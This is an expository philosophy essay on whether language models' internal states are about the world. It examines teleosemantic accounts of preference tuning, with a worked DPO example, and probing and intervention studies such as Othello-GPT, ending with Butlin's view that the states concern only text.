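Like the crude causal theory, the informational condition alone would leave no room for error, so the historical condition supplies the standard of correctness. The system must also use the information. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, later stages of vision use their responses, and evolution kept the cells for this reason. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, three notched discs make people see the sides of a triangle that isn't drawn. The cells may then respond even though there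 is no edge. If they do, they misrepresent, because their function is to detect edges.

These conditions are looser than Shea's. They do not specify which of a state's many correlations fixes its content, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about exact content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. If their argument works, it shows that a state is about something in the world, but not whether its content is, say, *capital city* or *seat of government*.

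### How text connects a model with uranium

A text-only language model receives only tokens, but it can be connected to the world indirectly. People write about things they have dealt with or heard about, so which words appear together depends partly on which things occur together. The form of a sentence can also resemble what it describes, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of the events. Linguists call this resemblance iconicity, and Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to argue against Bender and Koller's sharp separation of form from meaning.

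Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any and know of it only through a chain of people going back to those who have handled it, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, a language model is another link in the chain. Its states are what they call non-basic representations, because their content derives from the thoughts of the people who wrote the training text. Their meaning is not extrinsic on that account. A pupil's thoughts about uranium also derive from a teacher's, but they are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them.

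The comparison is imperfect because a pupil who reads about uranium already has concepts such as *metal* and *heavy*, which may come from seeing and lifting things, whereas a text-only model is connected to the world only through other people's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this dependence as a substantial difference from the biological case. It does not show that the model fails the informational condition, which requires only that a state carry information, however many people passed it on. But informational links are easy to find, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe finding one as the easiest part of their task, so the argument depends mostly on the historical condition.

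### From predicting tokens to getting facts right

In pre-training, a model succeeds to the extent that it assigns high probability to the actual next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. They contrast it with ultimate functions, broader goals that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a situation accurately or solving a practical problem. Similarly, a telegraph operator gets a message through by pressing a key in the right rhythm. The proximate function concerns only language and could support only relational grounding, whereas an ultimate function can involve the world outside language.

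A tuned model outputs only probabilities for tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores later training, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. But rejecting the inference does not show that a model has any function involving the world. We would also need to find a process that selected for such a function.

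Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference tuning, which follows pre-training, gives language models functions about the world. They treat training as a form of selection because it stabilises the roles that internal states play. Preference tuning selects for states that help to produce the answers people prefer. Where people prefer true answers, it selects for states that carry information about whatever makes those answers true. They conclude that these states are referentially grounded, because the states carry information about the world and were selected for doing so, and that the outputs these states help to cause are grounded too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can have the same result in limited domains such as board games.

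In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which output people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it reasonably close to its earlier behaviour. Developers usually ask for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that each of these standards involves the world. Advice on a dripping tap, for instance, is helpful only if following it would stop the drip. Even the earlier stage of training on sample instructions and responses might select for some world-involving functions, because a model can carry out many instructions well only by keeping track of facts.

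Their worked case considers only factual accuracy, the simplest of these standards. It starts with a pre-trained model that can follow instructions but has not been tuned for accuracy. Judges compare pairs of answers and rank them solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, though real raters may not reward truth so consistently. Developers then train the model on the rankings by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that does not require a reward model.

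### One update with a true and a false answer

For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the answer that the judge preferred and y⁻ the answer that the judge rejected. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that it gave before DPO began. The loss for this pair is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β { log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] }.

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the logarithms are natural, and β is a positive constant. The expression in curly brackets measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since DPO began. The loss falls as this expression grows. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

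Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 30 per cent, "Sydney" 60 per cent and all other answers together 10 per cent. The judge knows the capital is Canberra and prefers that answer. When tuning starts, π and π₀ are identical, so m is 0, σ(m) is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each answer has a single score that training adjusts directly, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. One step of gradient descent then raises the preferred answer's score by ηβσ(−m), where η is the learning rate, and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. With β = 0.1 and an unrealistically large η of 10, chosen to make the change easy to see, the amount is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. We multiply 0.30 by e^0.5 and 0.60 by e^(−0.5), leave 0.10 unchanged, and rescale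 so the probabilities sum to 1.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Sydney | 60.0% | 38.0% |
| Anything else | 10.0% | 10.4% |

The value of m is now 0.1 and the loss has fallen to 0.644.

Facts about Australia affect training only through the judge's choice between the answers, because the formula doesn't refer to them. If the judge had preferred "Sydney", the same step would have raised that answer from 60 to 78 per cent, so the example needs judges who rank by truth alone.

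On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, internal states get their functions from the weight changes that follow the ranking, when training reinforces states because they helped to produce true answers. The ranking by itself does not give any state a function. Suppose, in a slightly larger example, that two internal states, A and B, influence which of two answers the model favours, and that the judge ranks answers about the capitals of ten countries. State A favours the true answer for eight countries and state B for five. With the same settings, each pair raises the weight on a state's influence by 0.5 if the state favoured the preferred answer and lowers it by 0.5 if the state favoured the other. If training adds up the ten changes before applying them, A's weight rises by 3, from eight increases and two decreases, while B's stays the same.

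State A has therefore gained influence because it carried information about which answers were true, which is the kind of explanation the historical condition requires. A single pair could not have provided this explanation, since any state that favoured the word "Canberra" would have gained as much. The preferred answers for the ten countries have no word in common, but each one names the capital.

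### Why frequent errors do not remove the function

After the single update, the model still gives "Sydney" a probability of 38 per cent. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model can make many such mistakes, including hallucinations (fluent falsehoods), and still have states about the world. A state's function depends on which of its past effects explains why training reinforced it. State A favoured the wrong capital for two countries out of ten but still gained influence because it favoured the right one for the other eight. If it favours a wrong answer in future, it will fail to perform the function for which it was reinforced, and so it will misrepresent.

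The claim holds only where past success explains the reinforcement. State B favoured the true answer half the time but was not reinforced for doing so, so this round of training gave it no function of tracking capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière also restrict their conclusion to domains in which tuning emphasised accuracy. If the judges checked only geography, the argument gives no reason to think that the model's states about medicine acquired the same kind of function.

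A model might also give a false answer without misrepresenting anything, if it carries the right information but fails to use it. Harding's test, which involves correcting an activation and checking whether the output improves, can help distinguish this failure from misrepresentation. But Millière and Buckner point out that researchers can run such a test only after using a theory of content to determine what the state ought to track.

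### Is preference tuning too small a change to matter?

In 2024, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd for "a relatively marginal procedure" like preference tuning to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Grindrod argued that preference tuning is not why language models are so impressive. Pre-trained models already produce impressive text without it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate. Many simple organisms have states with intrinsic meaning, and a system without such states could still produce impressive outputs. Tuning may therefore add little to what a model can do but still change the standard by which its states are right or wrong.

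On a historical theory, that reply is correct. Two tomato sorters with exactly the same weights can have states with different contents if one trainer tasted the tomatoes and the other used a colour chart. If history can give the states of identical machines different contents, the size of the change that tuning makes cannot matter by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the consequences, including that a "Swamp LLM", which has a trained model's weights by pure chance, has no grounded states. Anyone who cannot believe these consequences has a reason to reject the historical condition altogether, whatever they think of preference tuning.

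But this reply does not answer one version of Grindrod's worry. If pre-training built a state that carries information about capitals, and tuning only slightly increased its influence, then the model has the state mainly because it helped to predict the next token, and that would be its selected-effects function. A defender of the view can answer that a trait can gain a function from whatever has recently maintained or strengthened it. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and flight is now among their functions. Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a similar view of biological functions in 1994. On this view, tuning could give an old state a new function if it strengthened the state because the state helped make the model's outputs true. It would not be enough for the state to survive tuning, because gradient descent largely preserves whatever makes no difference to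 the loss.

Grindrod's premise about performance has also weakened with time. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what language models can do. Millière and Buckner describe a further training stage that teaches the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and these models consistently do better on reasoning tasks than models without this training. Training after pre-training is therefore less marginal than it was, but a larger gain in performance does not by itself give any state a function about the world.

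*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises another doubt, about what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. The best answer is that content should help explain what the model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière think any good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from correlation, account for error, identify the vehicles of content and help predict the effects of interventions. For example, if a state is about which city is Australia's capital, and not only about which word tends to follow "the capital of Australia is", changing it should also affect what the model writes about where the parliament meets.

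In a comment on the same post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple devices, such as temperature controllers, until their internal states guide behaviour successfully, and that people judge the success in both cases. A teleosemanticist can accept that some controllers have states with simple contents, just as Shea accepts simple cases. The point about human judges is more serious, because intrinsic meaning has to be independent of interpreters. But the judge in the DPO example only compares two answers and never interprets state A. The judge's verdict helped shape the state, roughly as predators helped shape rabbits' hearing.

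### What follows for models with cameras and bodies

If referential grounding depends on a history of selection, then a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, illustrates why a camera may not be enough. One network converts images into vectors, another converts captions into vectors, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that CLIP has informational links with the world, since people took the photographs and described them. It also has a little sensorimotor grounding, because it connects words with pictures. But training rewards CLIP only for matching images with captions, so they doubt that its states have any function concerning the things in the pictures.

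Suppose someone posts a photograph of a wolf with the caption "my dog". Training rewards CLIP for matching the photograph with that caption, whereas a judge rating accuracy during tuning would reject the caption if they could recognise a wolf. A judge who made the same mistake as the person who posted it would reward the falsehood. The contrast between CLIP and the tuned language model therefore depends on how reliably tuning rewards true statements, or perhaps on what the developers intended it to reward.

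Other systems, such as Flamingo, connect an image encoder to an existing language model whose weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the combined system inherits whatever referential grounding the language model already had, and that the connection with images adds only sensorimotor grounding.

They reach a similar conclusion about SayCan, a robot system from 2022. Its language model breaks an instruction into small steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. The language model does not learn from the results. If the robot drops a cup, the language model's weights do not change, so its states gain no function from the robot's handling of cups.

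Vision-language-action models differ because they are also trained on movement. To make RT-2 and OpenVLA, for example, developers took models that already handled text and images and trained them to turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausible that this training gives the models' internal states new functions, because it favours states that carry information about the objects the robot has to handle. In a later post, they add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images and language together with records of movements and the robot's body position. On their account, some of these models' states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world.

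How far these examples support the view depends on what training rewards. RT-2 and OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so training rewarded them for reproducing the recorded movement, much as it rewarded CLIP for matching images to captions. It did not check whether their own movement would have lifted the cup. One could reply that their states still have functions about the world, because the demonstrations mostly succeeded and a model has to track the cup to match them. The same reasoning would give CLIP's states such functions, since most captions are accurate too. A robot whose weights change according to whether its own attempts succeed would be a clearer case.

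### Agents built from several components

Many AI agents now combine a language model with search tools, an external memory or programs that run code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest we may need a "modular metasemantics", a theory on which different components get their content through different histories and roles.

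Suppose an agent looks up a train, writes "platform 4" in a memory file and later uses the note to direct a passenger. The language model's states that read the note may have a long history of training, but the note is a few minutes old and no training has acted on it. If every component needed its own history of selection, the note would be meaningless to the agent, even though it helps the passenger reach the right platform. It would be more natural to say that the note gets its content from the functions of the components that write and read it.

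Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states do not match human concepts. A model might track a feature of the world that matters for prediction or reward but for which people have no word. Even in the DPO example, we described state A as tracking capitals because we had described the questions that way. Training reinforced the state because it favoured the answers that the judge preferred, and would have reinforced it equally for tracking any other feature that those answers shared.

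## The view that predicting text can be enough

Pre-training gives a network many useful states before preference tuning begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of these states may already be about the world, though they are more tentative about this than about their claims for tuning. They imagine a model that goes through only pre-training but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as a fully tuned one. Its states can't get their content from tuning, because it was never tuned. But some could still be about the world if learning to predict text can give a state the function of tracking something outside text.

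People write about a world that has structure, and that structure leaves patterns in their text. On this view, a network that tracks the structure can predict the text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences, so training for prediction should favour states that track the structure. A state favoured for this reason then has the function of tracking it.

### From prediction to compression

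The link between prediction and compression is a theorem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/16 costs four. The cost of a whole text is

L = −Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

Pre-training reduces this quantity, apart from the choice of units, so a better predictor lets us store the same text in fewer bits. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Delétang and colleagues (2024) for this equivalence between prediction and compression. Mathematicians have also proved that the quantity is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match those of the process that produces the text.

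Neither theorem constrains the inside of the network. Two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one contains a map of Europe and the other an enormous table of sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière connect compression to internal states by pointing out that there are far more ways to describe the world than states of the world to describe. If a corpus gives the capitals of 200 countries in the same 50 phrasings, a network that memorised every sentence would have to store 10,000 items, while one that stored the 200 pairings of country and capital and the 50 phrasings would need only 250. The pairings are latent variables, which explain why many different sentences turn out as they do but do not appear in the text as separate items.

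It is a conjecture that training will find a strategy more compact than memorising the text. The loss measures the bits needed to encode the text but not those needed to encode the network's weights, so it doesn't directly penalise a large network for memorising. Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to the Information Bottleneck principle of Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), according to which networks learn to keep only the information in their input that is relevant to the correct output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an experiment that fits this picture, in which researchers trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the network memorised the training sums and did badly on new ones. Much later in training it got the new sums right too, using an algorithm that places numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it lost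 the mechanism it had used for memorising. Because the experiment involved only arithmetic, it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with ordinary text.

Even if networks always found the more compact strategy, the argument would be incomplete. The 200 pairings could be about countries and their capitals, or about words, recording which city name usually completes a sentence about which country. Both take up the same space and lead to the same predictions wherever the text is accurate. Compression therefore gives us reason to expect latent variables, but not to think that they lie outside language.

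### Learning a task from the prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite in-context learning as support, in which a model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. A large corpus implicitly contains many tasks, such as recalling a date or finishing a proof, and training on all of them may give a network a general method for identifying the current task. Von Oswald and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers trained to predict sequences can develop such a method, in which the layers perform something like gradient descent on the examples as they process them. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that if the examples come from a task about the world, the model may form a temporary objective about the world and select activations that serve it.

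Their illustration comes from Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave the text-only model GPT-3 colour words paired with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen. After examples of reds alone, GPT-3 could extend the pattern to blues. In a companion experiment, GPT-3 had to say where a single 1 was in a grid of zeros. It learned this from examples too, even after Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids so that "left" and "right" no longer had their ordinary directions.

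Von Oswald and colleagues' findings are about the transformers they trained. That large language models treat ordinary prompts in the same way, and that this amounts to selection, are conjectures. The claim about selection is doubtful on a historical theory of function, because the activations exist only while the model processes the prompt, so no earlier success of theirs explains why they are there. The prompt also sets the standard the activations have to meet. GPT-3 adapted to the rotated grids just as it did to the normal ones, which suggests that it would also fit false examples.

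### Training as artificial selection

Functions can be derived more directly from the weights. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as a form of artificial selection. Weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that improve fitness do, and a configuration's contribution to reducing the loss determines its function. Changes in training are not random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics. They conclude that teleosemantic requirements are "broadly compatible with AI representation". This conclusion is weaker than the claim that selection is sufficient for content. They treat selection as one of five conditions that theories of representation impose, along with carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning and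 mirroring the structure of what is represented.

Selection for a low loss would, by itself, give the weights a function that concerns only tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in the 2024 version that representing the world could be an efficient way to achieve a low loss. A model predicting the words of a physics textbook would benefit from some internal grasp of physics, so training could select for the ability to track features of the world. The reply is coherent because a means to an end can also be a function. A heart valve has the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards because that is how it helps the heart pump. But the reply needs evidence that networks trained on prediction contain representations of the world, and the best evidence comes from a board game.

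### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, such as F5, D6 and C3. It does not record the discs' colours, which may change many times during a game.

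Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue transcripts of Othello games. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty when the game begins. It received no rules or board, and the tokens did not indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games generated by a program that made random legal moves.

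In the random games, all legal moves are about equally likely, so the best possible prediction divides the probability evenly among them. If 40 squares are empty and ten of them are legal moves, a network that spreads its probability evenly over all the empty squares has a loss of log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, on the next move. If it can pick out the legal squares, its loss falls to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Legality depends on the colours of discs across the board, so keeping track of those colours reduces the loss on this move by two bits.

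Othello-GPT learned to make this distinction. On games outside the training set, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02 per cent.

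They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only weigh the activations and add them up, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of squares in an untrained network, which suggests that the probe was not simply working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

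Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the encoding of an unchanged disc switches with every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes for black, white and empty. The new labels suit the task because they allow the same rule about legal moves to apply to both players.

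To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, both teams edited the activations to encode a board that differed from the real one in a single square. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe gave the desired reading. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Both teams then checked whether the network's predictions fitted the edited board. If N moves were legal on that board, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

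| Edit | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

No sequence of legal moves leads to the unreachable boards, so the network could not have found the right continuations for them by recalling similar transcripts. It must have combined what its activations encoded about the individual squares.

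The board explains only part of what Othello-GPT does. From about the thirtieth move, the correct set of legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But editing the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably uses more than one method at once.

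These experiments are strong evidence that the network meets Harding's criteria of Information and Use. To test for Misrepresentation, researchers would correct a wrongly encoded square and see whether this removes one of the network's rare illegal predictions.

### What later work confirms and qualifies

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned to play and picked up the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of one network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports, in its summary of earlier research, that linear encodings of the board appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and are stronger in those with more layers.

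Millière and Buckner report that Othello-GPT seems to have no single, consistent algorithm for working out the board. It relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise cite research by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which thousands of separate rules lead from board positions to moves. They also cite tests by Vafa and colleagues (2024) showing that models that do well on standard measures can differ greatly in how coherent their internal models are.

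The untidiness of Othello-GPT's rules matters less for content than it may seem to. Unlike the separate reflexes of Shea's wiping frog, the rules are connected, because they draw on shared encodings of the squares. Changing the encoding of one square alters the whole set of predicted moves as the game requires, so a patchwork of rules can still use a representation of the board. The findings do count against the stronger claim that the network represents the game as a coherent whole. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one, as someone planning a game would.

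### Is the board part of the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that whether Othello-GPT's states are correct depends on the actual state of the game, not merely on patterns in the transcripts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the board as an external state that the network tracks. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that Othello-GPT represents the board, but they describe the rules of Othello as "essentially a kind of language" in which only some moves are grammatical. They doubt that learning such rules shows that a network can model physical processes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the network had to infer everything about the game's structure from statistical regularities in the moves.

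The 20 million random games give the cautious view some support, because nobody played them. A program produced the moves, and the only board was a set of values inside that program. The more serious difficulty is that the moves completely determine the board. As Li and colleagues note, it is easy to write a program that computes the board from the moves. If Othello-GPT took full account of a transcript, it could not be wrong about the board. In this respect the board is like the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which is also hidden structure that a reader can recover from the words. It is unlike the capital of Poland, which the government could move tomorrow without changing any existing text.

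Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that prediction can select for states that track hidden structure, but that structure is not clearly outside the text. A better example would be a game in which a championship scorekeeper writes D2 when the player has put a disc on D3. The players' next moves would depend on the physical board, which now differs from the one the transcript implies. A network that detected the error would predict those moves better than one that treated the transcript as accurate. Training on many such games could favour states that track the physical board even where the text misreports it.

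Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that comes close to this. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit visible tokens with probabilities that depend on those states. The tokens usually leave some doubt about which state the process is in, so the best estimate from the visible sequence can be wrong about what produced it. The transformers' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, and they carried information about later tokens as well as the next one. The sources were again mathematical processes, however, so the experiment does not show that a model trained on ordinary text keeps track of cities or coconuts.

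### Matches with colours, places and dates

For models trained on ordinary text, the closest counterpart to the Othello results is evidence that relations among internal states match relations among things in the world, a match called structural correspondence. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks what this evidence could establish. He turns to structure partly because he sees a serious obstacle for accounts of content based on information. People often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

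Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave prompts containing colour words to three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system that assigns every colour a position in a three-dimensional space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama-2 models the names of places and events and trained linear probes to read locations and dates from the activations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes on the layer 50 activations for the last token of each name produced a recognisable map of the world and a timeline, even for names held out of the probes' training. The same directions predicted location for both cities and landmarks, and some individual neurons varied reliably with position or date.

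A match of this kind is not enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog does not represent the asteroids. In another example, which Williams takes from Shea, the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour. We could pair the neurons with objects so that the colour differences matched some relation among the objects, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its neurons.

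Besides coincidence, Williams considers a subtler explanation. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours are related. A model could predict words by using its match with this pattern of usage, without using its match with the colours themselves. The match with the colours would then be a side effect, like the correlation with redness in the tomato sorter trained to find ripe tomatoes.

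### Can a system that handles only text use a map of the world?

Like Shea, Williams requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and its success must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world.

There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between their internal vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how language models answer questions about capitals. When a model was about to output "Poland", certain layers added a particular vector to its activations, and the output became "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector to activations for other countries, which could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it made the capital more likely without changing the output, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the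 models may be computing the offset between a country and its capital and reusing it. If so, they are sensitive to at least this relation between vectors, though other relations, such as closeness, would need separate tests.

Dependence on the world is harder to establish. Williams calls a model text-bound if its inputs, outputs and training consist solely of text, apart from any human feedback. The rat's map of its surroundings helps it reach food, but a text-bound model doesn't have to reach anything. If its only job is to produce text, it may have no task at which it succeeds because its internal states match the world.

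Whether a model's output counts as a success depends on how we describe its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to produce the most likely continuation, because most people still write "Warsaw".

Williams uses training history to decide how to describe a model's task. Pre-training does not penalize a common continuation for being false, so the task of a purely pre-trained model is to produce probable text. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks human feedback can add tasks that involve being right about the world.

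But the task alone does not determine which correspondence a model exploits. A purely pre-trained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting probable text. Asked to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then change it to a mistake that such a writer would make. It might just as well rely only on statistics about words. Williams therefore answers the challenge by arguing that being text-bound does not rule out content about the world, though experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has such content.

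He proposes an experiment on cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could edit the activations at some layer to match either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and compare how each edit affects performance. For a purely pre-trained model, better performance would mean more probable text, and for a model tuned on human feedback it could mean more accurate answers.

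Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of such a test on two pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to find directions in the activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the country it was in, while pushing them towards those coordinates helped only a little. Williams has two reservations. Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although training had rewarded the models only for probable text. They also changed only how well the activations matched real geography, so we cannot tell whether a match with patterns of words would have mattered more.

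The choice of rival will matter in a full version of the test. A simple count of which words occur together would be easy to beat, because the text after "the capital of Australia is" differs from the text after "we flew to Australia and landed in". A fair rival would have to include how usage varies with context, and the more fully it does so, the better it will predict text. For a purely pre-trained model, a map of the facts can then do better than this rival only as an intermediate step that takes fewer resources to reach those predictions. The argument from compression gives some reason to expect this. Schoolbooks, travel guides and the mistakes of poor geographers all depend in different ways on where the capitals are, and one set of facts with adjustments for each kind of writer could take less space than a separate set of statistics for each.

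## The view that the states are about text or about human beliefs

One can accept that content depends on function and still deny that training on text gives a model any states about capitals or coconuts. The philosopher Patrick Butlin made an early case for this view in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). Butlin holds that the parts of a system get their functions from the whole system's job. A system that has to behave differently in different circumstances needs information about those circumstances, so we can infer what its states probably represent from what it is supposed to do.

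Butlin compares the language model GPT-3 with a hypothetical medical chatbot whose job is to work out what is wrong with a patient and recommend what to do. The chatbot would probably build up a record of the patient's symptoms during the conversation, such as a red patch on the calf. The quality of its advice would tend to depend on the record's accuracy, so the record is about the patient's skin. GPT-3's job is to continue a text in a likely way, so it needs to represent which words it has received, in what order, and which words tend to follow. On this argument, GPT-3 can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

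An obvious objection to the view that GPT-3's states are about text is that GPT-3 knows a good deal about the world. It answered 64.3 per cent of the questions on a trivia test correctly without any helpful context. But if it correctly answers that Richard I was king of England immediately before John, it might represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences to that effect are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because it also predicts that GPT-3 will repeat common misconceptions.

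Butlin thinks that only proper functions fix content. An artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its making or modification. Holding a door open is not a brick's proper function, because that use had no influence on how anyone made the brick. People can likewise use GPT-3 to look up kings, but in Butlin's view this makes no difference to what its states mean, because in 2021 its training had been purely linguistic.

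Butlin's negative argument applies in full only to base models, and most chatbots are now language models that developers have trained further to give useful answers. If this further training aimed at correct diagnoses, the model could have states about rashes. Butlin is therefore closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière on tuned models than on base models.

### Sharing concepts through a public language

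To understand "I have a headache", the medical chatbot would need the concept that the patient expresses with the word "headache". Butlin sets two conditions for having a concept. The system must be able to represent the thing and to recombine its representations. If it can represent that the skin is red and the plant is green, it must also be able to represent that the skin is green and the plant is red. Butlin expects a good medical chatbot to meet the second condition, since it would have to handle swelling in an ankle as well as on an abdomen.

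It is harder to see how a system that has never felt pain could share our concept of a headache. Butlin's answer relies on social externalism, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s. On this view, what a person's concept applies to depends partly on what the associated word means in their community, even if they don't fully understand the word. In one of Burge's examples, a patient suspects that arthritis has spread to their thigh. The patient is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But if the patient's concept applied to whatever they were inclined to call "arthritis", the suspicion would be correct. So to be wrong about arthritis, the patient must have the same concept as the doctor.

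Philosophers have proposed several ways words could pass on content like this. Putnam and Burge appealed to deference, a readiness to accept correction from experts. Laura and François Schroeter appeal to the way a thinker takes different uses of a word to be obviously about the same thing. When someone first hears of the "prairie style" in architecture, they acquire a concept that takes its content from the phrase. Fodor and Millikan treat what other people say as something like an instrument reading. If someone knows that a curlew is nearby only because a friend mentions hearing one, their concept tracks curlews through the friend.

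Butlin argues that each of these would work for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot calls a felt-pen mark a tattoo and the user corrects it. A well-made chatbot should then change how it uses the word, which is what deference requires. A current model with fixed weights can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but will lose it afterwards unless the system stores it. Its deference to usage in general comes mostly from training.

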